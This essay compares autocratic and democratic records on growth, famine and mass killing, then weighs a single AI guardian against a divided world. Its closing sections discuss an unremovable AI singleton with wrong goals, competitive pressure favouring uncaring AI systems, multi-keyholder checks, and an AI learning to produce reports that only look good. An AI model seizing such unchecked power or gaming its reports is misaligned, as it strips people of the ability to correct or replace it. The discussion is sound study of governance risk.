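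A single government would remove the danger of nuclear war between states, but not of nuclear civil war. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its warheads were spread across four new countries. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up theirs and had sent them to Russia by 1996. Rival states have also reduced the danger by agreement. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and Washington and Moscow have made most of the cuts since then, some under treaties. The Cato essay cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an agreement to protect the ozone layer, as evidence that states can solve shared problems without a world government. The remaining warheads could still kill a larger share of humanity than any war in the table, and the arms agreements last only as long as the rivals choose to keep them.

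## Evidence from modern governments

Mao's China combined three possible causes of extreme disasters: great size, tight central control and a ruler nobody could overrule. Other modern countries have only one or two of these, so comparing them makes it easier to separate the effects of each cause. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge was small, tightly controlled and ruled without checks. India has about as many people as China but has elections, independent courts and state governments.

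Most of the statistics are about economic growth, because nearly every country reports it and few publish honest counts of the people their governments have killed. Growth is a poor measure of deaths, but wars, purges and famines usually wreck an economy, so growth figures give some idea of which governments have the most extreme results.

### Bigger successes and bigger failures

Sah predicted in 1991 that societies with fewer decision-makers would have more variable economies. Almeida and Ferreira (2002) tested this in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance* and found that growth varied more under autocracy, both between countries and over time within them. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. In Econlib's *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes their finding that the variance was 4.5 times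 as large in dictatorships as in democracies, which makes the standard deviation about twice as large. He adds that the communist countries' figures now look far too good, and that correcting them would widen the gap.

Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu also found in 2007 that very good and very bad growth were much more common in autocracies. They concluded that in the successful autocracies, a group of powerful people, such as the leaders of a ruling party, could remove a bad ruler without losing power themselves.

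*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) has the longest record, covering 184 countries and going as far back as 1789. Over whole decades, income per person grew by an average of 1.0 percent a year in autocracies and 2.4 percent in democracies, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points. In the worst 5 percent of decades for each type of government, income per person shrank by at least 2.7 percent a year in autocracies and 0.5 percent a year in democracies. Over a decade, those rates add up to losses of about a quarter and about 5 percent.

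These standard deviations imply a variance only 2.3 times as large in autocracies, about half of Almeida and Ferreira's ratio, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the method. Part of the gap also comes from which countries are autocracies. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself at other times, the link between autocracy and volatile growth weakened. It remained statistically significant with a fine-grained measure of democracy but not with a simple split between democracies and autocracies.

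Dependence on a single export could produce the same pattern, since many oil producers are autocracies and oil prices swing widely. In *Democracy, Volatility, and Economic Development*, Mobarak (2005) controlled for how diversified each economy was and still found steadier growth in more democratic countries. To rule out other common causes, he used whether a country was Muslim to help predict how democratic it was. This method works only if Muslim countries have no other reason for volatile growth. Oil is an obvious one, although his diversification measures should capture some of its effect.

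Research since 2020 links autocracy more strongly to economic failure than to economic success. Rizio and Skali (2020) examined leaders from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth were no more common than chance would predict, but autocrats with unusually bad growth were more common. Imam and Temple (2023), in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, sorted five-year periods into growth, stagnation and collapse. Collapses lasted longer under autocracy, and stagnation was more likely to turn into collapse. A later version of the paper covers 123 developing countries between 1971 and 2016. Imam and Temple describe a pattern and don't try to prove that autocracy caused it.

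Good growth under an autocrat also doesn't mean that he cares about his people. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, scored more than 100 countries on outcomes that a benevolent ruler would want, such as health, education and other public goods. Democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to score above any given cutoff, including the very high scores that a few autocracies should have reached if some autocrats were unusually benevolent. So although an autocracy may have a chance of very fast growth, there is little sign that it has a similar chance of caring exceptionally well for the public.

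### When a ruler dies

Leaders may get credit or blame for events they didn't cause. A slump can bring down a ruler, for example, and the next one may get credit for the recovery. To avoid this problem, *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The economy did not determine when they died, so an unusual change in growth afterwards probably came from the change of leader.

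For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They then divided the variance of these changes by the variance that ordinary ups and downs would produce. The result, *J*, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31. If the abilities of successive leaders are unrelated, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises yearly growth by

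yearly standard deviation of growth × √[(*J* − 1) / years in each average]

The yearly standard deviation was 6 percentage points, so the effect is 6 × √(0.31 / 5), or about 1.5 points a year. Over a decade this would make a country about 16 percent richer.

The estimate rises to 2.1 points for autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them. It was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature than in those with one. In Mozambique, an extreme case, income per person shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land and fought an insurgency. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, income per person grew by 2.4 percent a year. South Africa had armed the insurgents, so the decline was not entirely Machel's fault.

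Economic growth was about as likely to fall as to rise after a leader died. Some countries got a better ruler and others a worse one, as one would expect if personal power mainly makes results more variable. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars, but wars are so rare that a sample of 57 leaders' deaths might not reveal one, and famines are even rarer.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accept that leaders affect growth but doubt that anybody can tell which ones do. They estimated the contributions of 646 leaders who had ruled for at least three years, and for 602 of those leaders they couldn't distinguish the contribution from zero. The 602 include Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom.

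The difficulty is that growth jumps around from year to year for many other reasons. Ignoring lasting differences between countries, the share of unusual growth that their method credits to a leader is

variance of leaders' effects / (variance of leaders' effects + yearly variance of other causes / years in power)

In autocracies, the estimated standard deviation of leaders' effects is 1.35 points and that of other causes is 5.0, so an autocrat who rules for six years gets credit for about 30 percent of any unusual growth. In democracies, the two figures are 1.04 and 2.6, so a leader gets credit for 49 percent over the same period.

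The gap between 1.35 and 1.04 could be due to chance, which weakens Jones and Olken's contrast between autocrats and democrats. These figures imply that if one leader ruled for a whole decade, leaders would account for only about a quarter of the extra variance in autocracies. Most of the rest would be noise, which includes wars, commodity prices and bad statistics. However, the method assumes that each leader has one constant effect throughout his rule. If a ruler wrecks the economy for three years and then reverses his policy, the method counts most of the damage as noise, so it is poor at detecting disasters like the Great Leap Forward.

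### Restraints inside an autocracy

In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared autocrats who answer to a party or a group of generals with autocrats who answer to nobody. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in autocracies with working institutions, and 1.4 percent in autocracies where one person or a small clique held power. After adjusting for earlier growth and for differences between countries, they found that a change from democracy to personal rule lowered income by about 1 percent in the first year.

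That result depends on how one measures personal rule. It appeared in three of the seven main comparisons, and the six measures agree so poorly that Mao's rule counts as personal under some and not others. But whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the difference was concentrated in autocracies under personal rule.

Party rule seems to do more to raise average growth than to protect against slumps. In Blattman and colleagues' data, growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. In *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016) likewise found that party-based autocracies had stronger growth accelerations than democracies but were no better at limiting slumps.

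The Soviet Union after Stalin's death in 1953 helps separate the effects of personal rule from those of central control. The country was as large as before, and planners in Moscow still ran the economy, but the party's leaders could now restrain the top leader. Stalin had kept exporting grain during the famine of 1932–1933. When the harvest failed in 1963, Khrushchev bought about 10 million tons of grain abroad, and the following year his colleagues removed him from office. The Soviet Union was also richer by then, so restraints on the leader may not fully explain why it avoided another famine. Still, central planning of a vast country did not inevitably lead to mass starvation.

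### Elections, newspapers and famine

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He thought this was because a free press tells the government that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. Famines rarely threaten more than 5 or 10 percent of a population, so even a poor government can usually afford to prevent one. It can hire the people at risk for public works so that they can buy food with their wages.

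India is his main example. Its last enormous famine was in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, public works employed about five million people at their peak. China had no opposition parties or free newspapers in 1959 to force its leaders to change course.

Sen did not think India had the better record overall. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates, which were about 12 per thousand in India and 7 in China. For India's 781 million people in 1986, the difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years India had more extra deaths than the Great Leap famine caused. Starvation in a district makes headlines and can embarrass a minister, but an infant death rate that stays high for years does not become news.

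Much of China's advantage dates from Mao's rule, when life expectancy rose from roughly 40 to more than 60 years. The same government was responsible for both the worst famine in history and one of the fastest improvements in health. The Indian state of Kerala, which had competitive elections, reached about the same life expectancy as China by the 1980s, so a country doesn't need a dictator to get such results. India's failure elsewhere had more to do with neglect of schools and clinics than with its elections.

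Critics have proposed several exceptions to Sen's rule about famine. In the Indian state of Bihar, a drought in 1966–67 caused severe hunger, and researchers dispute how many people died. Some estimates put the excess deaths in Maharashtra, which Sen cited as a success, at 130,000. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had deadly food crises under elected governments. The largest exception may be Sudan, where a famine in the south killed about 250,000 people in 1988 while an elected government was fighting a civil war there.

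Sen could reply that Sudan's democracy wasn't functioning in the south, where the war had prevented much of the voting. That is reasonable, but if every famine counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could disprove the rule. Most democracies are also rich enough to avoid famine whatever their politics. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that poor countries with elections and a free press have had hunger and some famine deaths, but nothing close to the scale of the Great Leap famine.

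### Killing by governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to count everyone governments had murdered, including people they knowingly worked or starved to death. In *Death by Government* (1994), he put the total for 1900–1987 at 169 million. He attributed about 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian governments, 29 million to other authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. He concluded that the more power a government has, the more people it kills.

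Rummel collected published estimates, however unreliable, and chose a figure between the lowest and the highest, so a few wild guesses could raise his result a great deal. The historian Tomislav Dulić found this problem in Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia. The Soviet figures are worse. Rummel attributed 62 million deaths to the Soviet government, including 39 million from forced labor, but archives opened later recorded fewer than 2 million deaths in Stalin's camps. The archival records are incomplete, but not by enough to explain the difference.

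He later raised his total to 262 million, mostly by adding the Great Leap famine and a much higher figure for European colonies. Several colonial powers had elected governments at home, so the higher colonial figure makes his contrast between democracies and dictatorships less clear. But the contrast would remain even after large corrections. If the Soviet government killed a third as many people as he estimated, totalitarian governments would still account for about three-quarters of the reduced total.

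Barbara Harff, another political scientist, made a more careful comparison in 2003. She studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997, and asked why 35 of them led to genocide or political mass murder. Because every case was already a crisis, she avoided comparing peaceful democracies with dictatorships at war. Autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit mass killing. An ideology that excluded part of the population and a history of genocide also raised the risk.

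Raw totals like Rummel's don't show whether large states are more dangerous. The Soviet Union, China and Nazi Germany account for about 70 percent of the 169 million people he estimated governments had killed, partly because they ruled so many people. When he ranked governments by the share of their people they killed each year, the Khmer Rouge came first.

### Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist movement, captured Phnom Penh on April 17, 1975, and immediately drove about two million people out of the city. The new government abolished money, markets and private property and put nearly everybody to work on collective farms. Its leaders had admired Mao's China and promised a "Super Great Leap Forward". They demanded three tons of rice per hectare, more than twice the usual prewar yield. Local officials who feared execution sent away grain that their villages needed,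 much as Chinese officials had.

The historian Ben Kiernan estimates that about 1.7 million people died in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, or 21 percent of a population of nearly 8 million. The demographer Patrick Heuveline's central estimate is 1.9 million. Executions probably caused about half of the deaths, and hunger, disease and overwork caused most of the others. Even by the lower estimate, Cambodia lost three times as large a share of its population as China did by the highest estimate of the Great Leap famine.

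| Disaster | Population of the state | Could anyone remove the ruler peacefully? | Deaths as a share of the state's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–1961 | About 650 million | In practice, no | 2.5–7% |
| Cambodia, 1975–1979 | About 8 million | No | 21–24% |
| North Korea, 1990s | About 22 million | No | About 3–5% |
| Maharashtra drought, India, early 1970s | About 580 million | Yes | About 0.02%, on a high estimate |

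The North Korean famine followed decades of collective farming, the loss of Soviet aid, and floods. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and the table uses 600,000 to one million. North Korea was a small state bordering a far richer Korean one, yet it lost a share of its population comparable to China's.

These cases show that a small state can suffer as badly as a huge one, but they don't show that it is equally likely to. There have been dozens of small dictatorships since 1945, so the worst of them would look extreme even if most were harmless. Cambodia had also just come out of a civil war and heavy American bombing, which had already ruined much of its farming.

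Cambodia's neighbors did little to reduce the deaths while the Khmer Rouge were in power. Only about 34,000 Cambodians reached Thailand before the end of 1978, although more escaped to Vietnam. Vietnam's invasion ended the killing after nearly four years. Beijing took about half as long to act on the famine after local officials knew of it. But nobody inside Cambodia seemed able to stop the Khmer Rouge, so without the invasion more people would probably have died.

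### Large states with checks

India is also the best case for testing whether a huge state becomes dangerous without checks on its power, because it briefly lost them. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. She soon postponed elections and dismissed Tamil Nadu's opposition-led state government. Her government then set sterilization quotas to slow population growth. Officials under pressure to meet them withheld pay, rations or licenses from people who refused, and sometimes used force. Doctors sterilized about 8.3 million people in 1976–77, three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations.

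India's size had not changed, but the press and the opposition could no longer expose abuses. Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The next government ended the forced sterilizations. China's one-child policy, which also relied on quotas and forced operations, began in 1980 and lasted 35 years. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors performed about 20 million sterilizations.

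Indian voters also had their own states to compare. Kerala's birth rate fell at least as fast as China's during the 1980s, without compulsion, and Sen used this to argue that force had been unnecessary. Differences among a country's provinces can thus provide some of the benefit of having neighbors, as long as people are free to publish the results.

Elections and courts don't prevent every sudden national mistake. On the evening of November 8, 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that banknotes making up 86 percent of India's cash by value would stop being legal tender at midnight. The central bank's board had approved the plan only hours earlier. No state could opt out, so people across a country of 1.3 billion stood in line for money. The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that the cash shortage reduced growth in economic activity by at least 2 percentage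 points that quarter. The harm was brief, though, and newspapers could report it from the first day.

Checks also protect some people less than others. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, from their homes into camps, and the Supreme Court upheld their removal in 1944. The victims were a small minority whom most voters distrusted. A large democracy can therefore do serious harm to a group that can't win allies, even if it would never starve a tenth of its electorate.

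### What remains for size

Unchecked rule deserves most of the blame that Diamond and others place on Chinese unity. Cambodia and North Korea each lost a large share of their people without being continental empires, while India, with a population close to China's, has had no comparable famine since independence. Central control lets a ruler carry out a ruinous order, but the Soviet Union kept most of that control after Stalin and avoided mass starvation.

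The modern evidence is against Hume's argument that large states tend to become absolute. If he was right, size would be partly to blame for government-made disasters. The political scientist John Gerring and colleagues found in 2018 that power tends to be less concentrated in more populous countries, probably because one person can't supervise so many people and has to delegate. Davide Furceri and Georgios Karras showed in 2007, with data on 167 countries, that large countries also have steadier economies, probably because a bad year in one region or industry matters less in a bigger economy.

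But size determines how many people one order can reach. If Mao's government had killed the same share of its people as the Khmer Rouge, more than 130 million would have died. Size also affects whether outsiders can intervene. Vietnam had about six times as many people as Cambodia and could overthrow the Khmer Rouge in weeks. No country could have overthrown China's government in 1960 without starting a war that might have killed more people than the famine.

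The example of the ten kings and their emperor gives a rough idea of how these effects compare. Suppose that good checks make a government three and a half times less likely to order a disaster, a ratio taken from Harff's study of countries in crisis. The expected loss per decade would be about 0.14 percent of the population under an emperor with such checks, compared with 0.5 percent under ten kings without them. But the standard deviation would be higher under the emperor, at 1.2 percent compared with 0.7 percent under the kings. If the kings had equally good checks, their expected loss would match the emperor's and their standard deviation would fall to about 0.4 percent.

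## From empires to a single AI guardian

In the example of the ten kings, the worst any ruler could do was kill a tenth of his own subjects, and no private person could do anything comparable. Some future technologies could change that. If a few thousand individuals could each destroy a city or start a pandemic, borders and elections would give little protection, and people might want a single power that could stop all of them.

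### When anyone could destroy everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. A government could ban physics research, but somebody would still work out how to build the bomb, and no police force could confiscate all the world's glass and batteries.

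Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that some people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't argue that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

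He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 would still get through.

Weapons that anyone can make require preventive policing in every country, because one country that failed to watch its laboratories could release a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere. Policing at home doesn't help if a new weapon gives a huge advantage to whichever state strikes first. It may even make wars bloodier, since a state that controls its citizens closely can tax and conscript more of them. Preventing a first strike requires an authority above the states. Bostrom thinks preventive policing and such an authority would together protect the world from most black balls.

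Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and human officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. The system might have to exist before the danger appears, because a blogger could explain how to misuse a laboratory's result within days of its publication. But he admits that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for use by anyone who gained control of it.

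In this scenario, AI only sorts the video, and people make the decisions. An AI guardian would also make and enforce the decisions.

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) focus on rivalry between states and argue that a world system of governance would lower the risk of human extinction. It would make war between great powers less likely and end arms races that are dangerous even in peacetime. For example, the Soviet bioweapons program could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and anthrax spores escaped from one of its facilities in 1979. A world system would also help with dangers whose solutions require trust. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one toward it, and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction unless trusted global institutions existed first.

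The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help much. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason to care about human survival as the US government does now. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come from ending the rivalry, not from stronger concern. This is a good answer, but ending the rivalry doesn't require a single ruler. Their world system could be anything from a close union of states to a world state with a monopoly on force. They also discuss the political scientist Daniel Deudney's proposal to keep separate states and put their most destructive weapons under controls that require several independent authorities to agree.

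So the case for one guardian depends on the looser arrangements failing and on the guardian not becoming a danger itself. Jebari and Adler answer the objections that a world system might come too late, fall apart or prove impossible to build, but they don't discuss whether it might turn against the people it governs.

### A government that needs to fail only once

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global state would itself be a catastrophic risk. Many of the deadliest events in history were governments killing or starving their own people, and a world government with the surveillance Bostrom describes would be unusually well equipped to do it again. Even if it sincerely wanted to protect humanity, it would first have to stay in power, which would give it reason to silence dissenters, hold back inventions that might strengthen a rival, and build dangerous weapons of its own. If it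 was less sincere, it could use the same tools to enrich a favored group. Governments already subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming, and Tabarrok sees no reason why a larger one would resist the lobbies behind those subsidies.

Several readers objected, mostly correctly, that Bostrom analyzes global surveillance more than he recommends it. He presents the vulnerable world as one reason for stronger governance and declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He names some of those reasons, including that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow experiments that could show people a better way. But the readers' objection doesn't address Tabarrok's main point, which is that a surveillance state would be a bad bet even for somebody who cared only about preventing catastrophes.

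Tabarrok would rather speed up invention so that defenses, such as cheap vaccines, arrive soon after the dangers they counter. But a vaccine protects nobody until people have taken it, and a defense has to work everywhere because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Another critic suggested that close surveillance might be worth having temporarily, during a period of unusual danger. Tabarrok replied that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back. Governments do sometimes give them up, as Britain did when it abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, seven years after the war. But British ministers had to face voters and judges, and a world government might not have to.

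Bryan Caplan is more concerned with how long a world tyranny would last. In a summary of his chapter on totalitarianism for Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lost a war after twelve years, and Soviet and Chinese rule became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. To outlast its founder, a regime needs successors who believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it also has to keep up with them, which means exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas that may destroy their faith. A world government would have nobody to keep up with and could shut those ideas out.

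North Korea doesn't fit this theory well. The regime has lasted more than 75 years beside a far richer and freer neighbor, and power has passed from father to son twice. Rivals evidently don't always bring down a totalitarian regime. Still, North Korea has fallen far behind the South and depends on outside trade and aid, so it is a poor model for a regime that wants to dominate others.

In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He warns people who want to unite the world against catastrophes that "unification itself is the greater threat". In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours uses what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of lasting totalitarianism below 1 percent. Both figures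 are guesses, and their definitions differ, but neither chance is negligible if the result would be permanent.

In a more general argument, the economist Robin Hanson compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month and for whom a suicidal mood is always fatal. To reach the age of 83, that person would need a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would have to avoid a self-destructive policy in every period of its existence, because there would be no other government to survive its mistake.

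Hanson's readers pointed out that governments don't change their minds at random. Elections and courts can delay a drastic policy until the mood passes. A more serious problem is that division increases the danger if any one state can destroy everybody, as with the escaped pathogen in the ten kingdoms. Hanson's argument therefore supports division only if a single state's failure leaves others alive, an assumption that Bostrom's black balls would break.

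Hanson doubts that such inventions are coming. In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend and found none. His challenge was fair in 2018, but a trend in guns and bombs is a weak guide to what one person could do with a team of AI agents.

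### Second chances

The technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a world run by one supremely powerful AI with a plural world in which almost everyone has access to strong AI systems. He thinks history clearly favors the second, because plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for the freedom and well-being of their people, while excessive concentration of power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He would put the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different, because fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments.

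The modern comparison of democracies and dictatorships supports much of this. But no plural society has had to live with a weapon that any of its members could use to kill billions, so we can't learn from history how one would cope. Naam also groups together two kinds of plurality. India, with its courts and state governments, is a plural society under one national government, while Europe in 1914 was a set of rival states.

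Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, set out the trade-off in January 2026. The builders of a guardian get only one attempt, because nobody can correct it if they give it the wrong goals, and people have hardly ever solved hard problems without trial and error. Researchers in 2015 could not have designed safety methods for today's language models, because they didn't know what the models would be like. Methods that worked reasonably well came only after several years of practice on earlier systems. In a world with many AI systems of similar power, a badly designed one would do limited damage, and its successors could be better.

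But competition has its own danger. Suppose that two AI systems start at the same size, and one spends a tenth of its resources on helping people while its rival spends everything on growth. If their resources grow in proportion to what they invest, and the rival doubles every year, the helpful system grows by only 90 percent a year. After 14 years the rival is about twice as large. Over many generations, this pressure could leave the world to systems that care nothing for human beings, even if all of them started with good intentions. A guardian without competitors could keep helping people indefinitely without being overtaken.

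Second chances are worth much only if the first failure is survivable. Millidge says survival depends on whether attack or defense is easier. If defense is at least as easy as attack, the well-behaved majority can contain a rogue system, as a society contains its criminals. If attack is much easier, one rogue can ruin everyone, and a world with many AI systems gets no more second chances than a world with a single guardian.

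### Six premises from history

The historical case against a guardian can be written as an argument:

1. A single ruler makes large mistakes because subordinates hide bad news from him.
2. Officials carry out those mistakes, and often enlarge them, because they fear punishment or want promotion.
3. A ruinous policy can last as long as the ruler who ordered it.
4. Rulers who receive power for one purpose use it for others.
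5. The better a ruler can enforce his orders, the more harm a bad order does.
6. If one ruler governs everyone, no outside state is left to limit the harm.

Therefore a guardian over all humanity would sooner or later cause a disaster that reached everybody and that nobody could stop.

The premises describe human rulers and their human officials, and an AI guardian would differ on every point.

A guardian's clearest advantage over an empire is better information, which makes it safer. It wouldn't depend on frightened provincial officials, as the Chinese government did in 1959. It could estimate harvests from satellite images, compare the estimates with hospital records and food prices, and check all of these against what millions of people told it directly.

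The advantage has limits. People who know that a powerful system is watching them may stop saying what they think, and Bostrom himself worries that total surveillance would make people guarded and conventional. A guardian could then measure everyone's calorie intake accurately but misjudge whether they were content. A review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) highlights a claim in its chapter on totalitarianism that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. The Great Leap famine fits this claim, since the regime discovered it late but then provided relief quickly. Better data also make no difference if the ruler doesn't care what they show.

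Ambition and fear among officials would largely disappear, because copies of one AI system wouldn't need to compete for promotion or fear a purge. Millidge adds that they could exchange information at the speed of computers, without the misunderstandings and selfish factions that weaken large human organizations. The copies also wouldn't invent harvests to please a superior, as county secretaries did under Mao. An AI system that learned from rewards might still learn to produce reports that only look good, but its designers could at least test for that, which Mao never did with his officials.

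But human officials also disobey, as Ming officials did over sea trade, and their disobedience can save lives. A guardian that acted through its own machines would have no such officials. I expect disasters would be less frequent, because nobody would exaggerate a bad order, but the worst disaster would be larger, because nobody would quietly fail to carry the order out.

80,000 Hours lists three forces that have ended past totalitarian regimes: foreign competition, resistance at home, and the difficulty of replacing a leader. The third may not apply to an AI system, because it doesn't age and error-correcting software could keep its goals the same for thousands of years. That would help a country with an excellent ruler, which has reason to fear the succession. But the death of a very bad ruler can be a great mercy. Nobody could have counted on Stalin's colleagues to remove him, for example.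 Because it wouldn't die of old age, a guardian with bad goals would be more dangerous than any emperor, unless people kept the ability to replace it.

Limiting a guardian to a few protective tasks could do more than anything else to make it safer. Emperors claimed authority over everything, but a guardian might only have to stop engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom notes that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes and the power to settle interstate disputes that could devastate civilization. Neither power would have let a ruler set grain quotas, sterilize villagers or ban trade with Japan.

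The hard part is keeping the guardian's job narrow. The Roman republic appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, until Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC. The Qing evacuation of the coast began as a defense against one enemy fleet. A guardian that had to prevent engineered pandemics would need to watch every laboratory, and it might conclude that it also had to control schools, computers and its own critics. If nobody could overrule it, it alone would decide the limits of its job.

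Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before a surveillance system can operate. Suppose three keyholders must all agree, and each approves 80 percent of good requests and 30 percent of bad ones, like the reviewers in the earlier example. Together they would approve fewer than 3 percent of the bad requests but only 51 percent of the good ones, which is a serious drawback if a good request means stopping a pandemic. A guardian that needed their permission would also no longer be a singleton, since the keyholders could overrule it.

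The ability to enforce orders makes a guardian more dangerous. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson observes that ancient governments usually ran only a small part of society, with a few more totalitarian experiments in places like Egypt and China. Modern dictators have more control, but they still need soldiers who will shoot. The Romanian army changed sides during an uprising in December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell within days, but autonomous weapons would not change sides. Yet a guardian too weak to enforce a bad order everywhere would also be too weak to stop 8,000 people with easily made bombs, so its builders couldn't remove this danger without giving up much of the protection.

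In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson argues that a world government of any existing type would be too incompetent to last long. He is more worried about a competent one with the wrong goals. For example, a government told to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased might do both very well, prevent any rival from arising, and let humanity shrink comfortably toward extinction. An AI guardian would be competent by design, so people couldn't rely on its incompetence to protect them.

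A single AI guardian would also leave no outside state to intervene, a danger that no empire has fully posed. Outsiders did little to shorten the Great Leap famine, but sometimes only a foreign army could end a catastrophe, as in Cambodia.

A guardian with a narrow remit could leave the world's states in place, with their own laws, schools and economies. People could still move between countries and compare their policies, and a foolish farm policy would harm only the country that adopted it. But they could never compare the guardian with another one. If the guardian held back a useful medicine because the research looked dangerous, no country would be free to make the medicine and show that the fear was unfounded.

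The conclusion that a guardian would "sooner or later" cause a disaster doesn't follow from Chinese history, because the first two premises, which explain why emperors made mistakes, apply only weakly to a guardian. An AI could fail for reasons no emperor did, such as a flaw in its training or an attacker who altered its software. The last two premises, on enforcement and the lack of outsiders, apply more strongly to a guardian than to any Chinese government, but they concern what happens after a failure, not how often failures occur.

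### How long a guardian would take to pay off

Much of a guardian's risk may come at the start, when nobody yet knows whether its builders gave it the right goals. An invented calculation shows how that changes the comparison. Suppose that the guardian has a 10 percent chance of failing when it takes power and a 0.1 percent chance per century after that, while a divided world has a 2 percent chance of failing in each century. Failure means a loss from which humanity never recovers, whether that is extinction or permanent tyranny. After *t* centuries, the chances of having avoided failure are

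guardian: 0.9 × 0.999^*t*

divided world: 0.98^*t*

The two are equal after about 5.5 centuries. The last column of the table is for a guardian whose later risk is also 2 percent per century.

| Time | Divided world | Guardian, 0.1% later risk | Guardian, 2% later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| 550 years | 89% | 90% | 81% |
| 1,000 years | 82% | 89% | 74% |
| 10,000 years | 13% | 81% | 12% |

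For more than five centuries after the safer guardian was built, the chance of having survived would be lower than if no guardian had been built. After ten thousand years, it would be about six times as high. Building the guardian with the higher later risk would never improve the chance of survival, because it adds the initial risk without reducing the risk afterward.

The guardian also fails to catch up if the divided world becomes safe on its own. Jebari and Adler discuss the "time of perils" hypothesis, in which extinction risk is high for a few centuries and then falls permanently. If the divided world's risk dropped to 0.1 percent per century after three centuries, its total risk up to that point would be only about 6 percent, less than the guardian's initial 10 percent. A guardian is worth its initial risk only if it prevents a larger total risk later.

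The guardian overtakes the divided world much sooner if the present is more dangerous. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If every century were that dangerous, the guardian would be ahead in less than sixty years. But Ord attributed more than half of that risk to AI, so a hasty attempt to build a guardian could be one of the dangers he had in mind.

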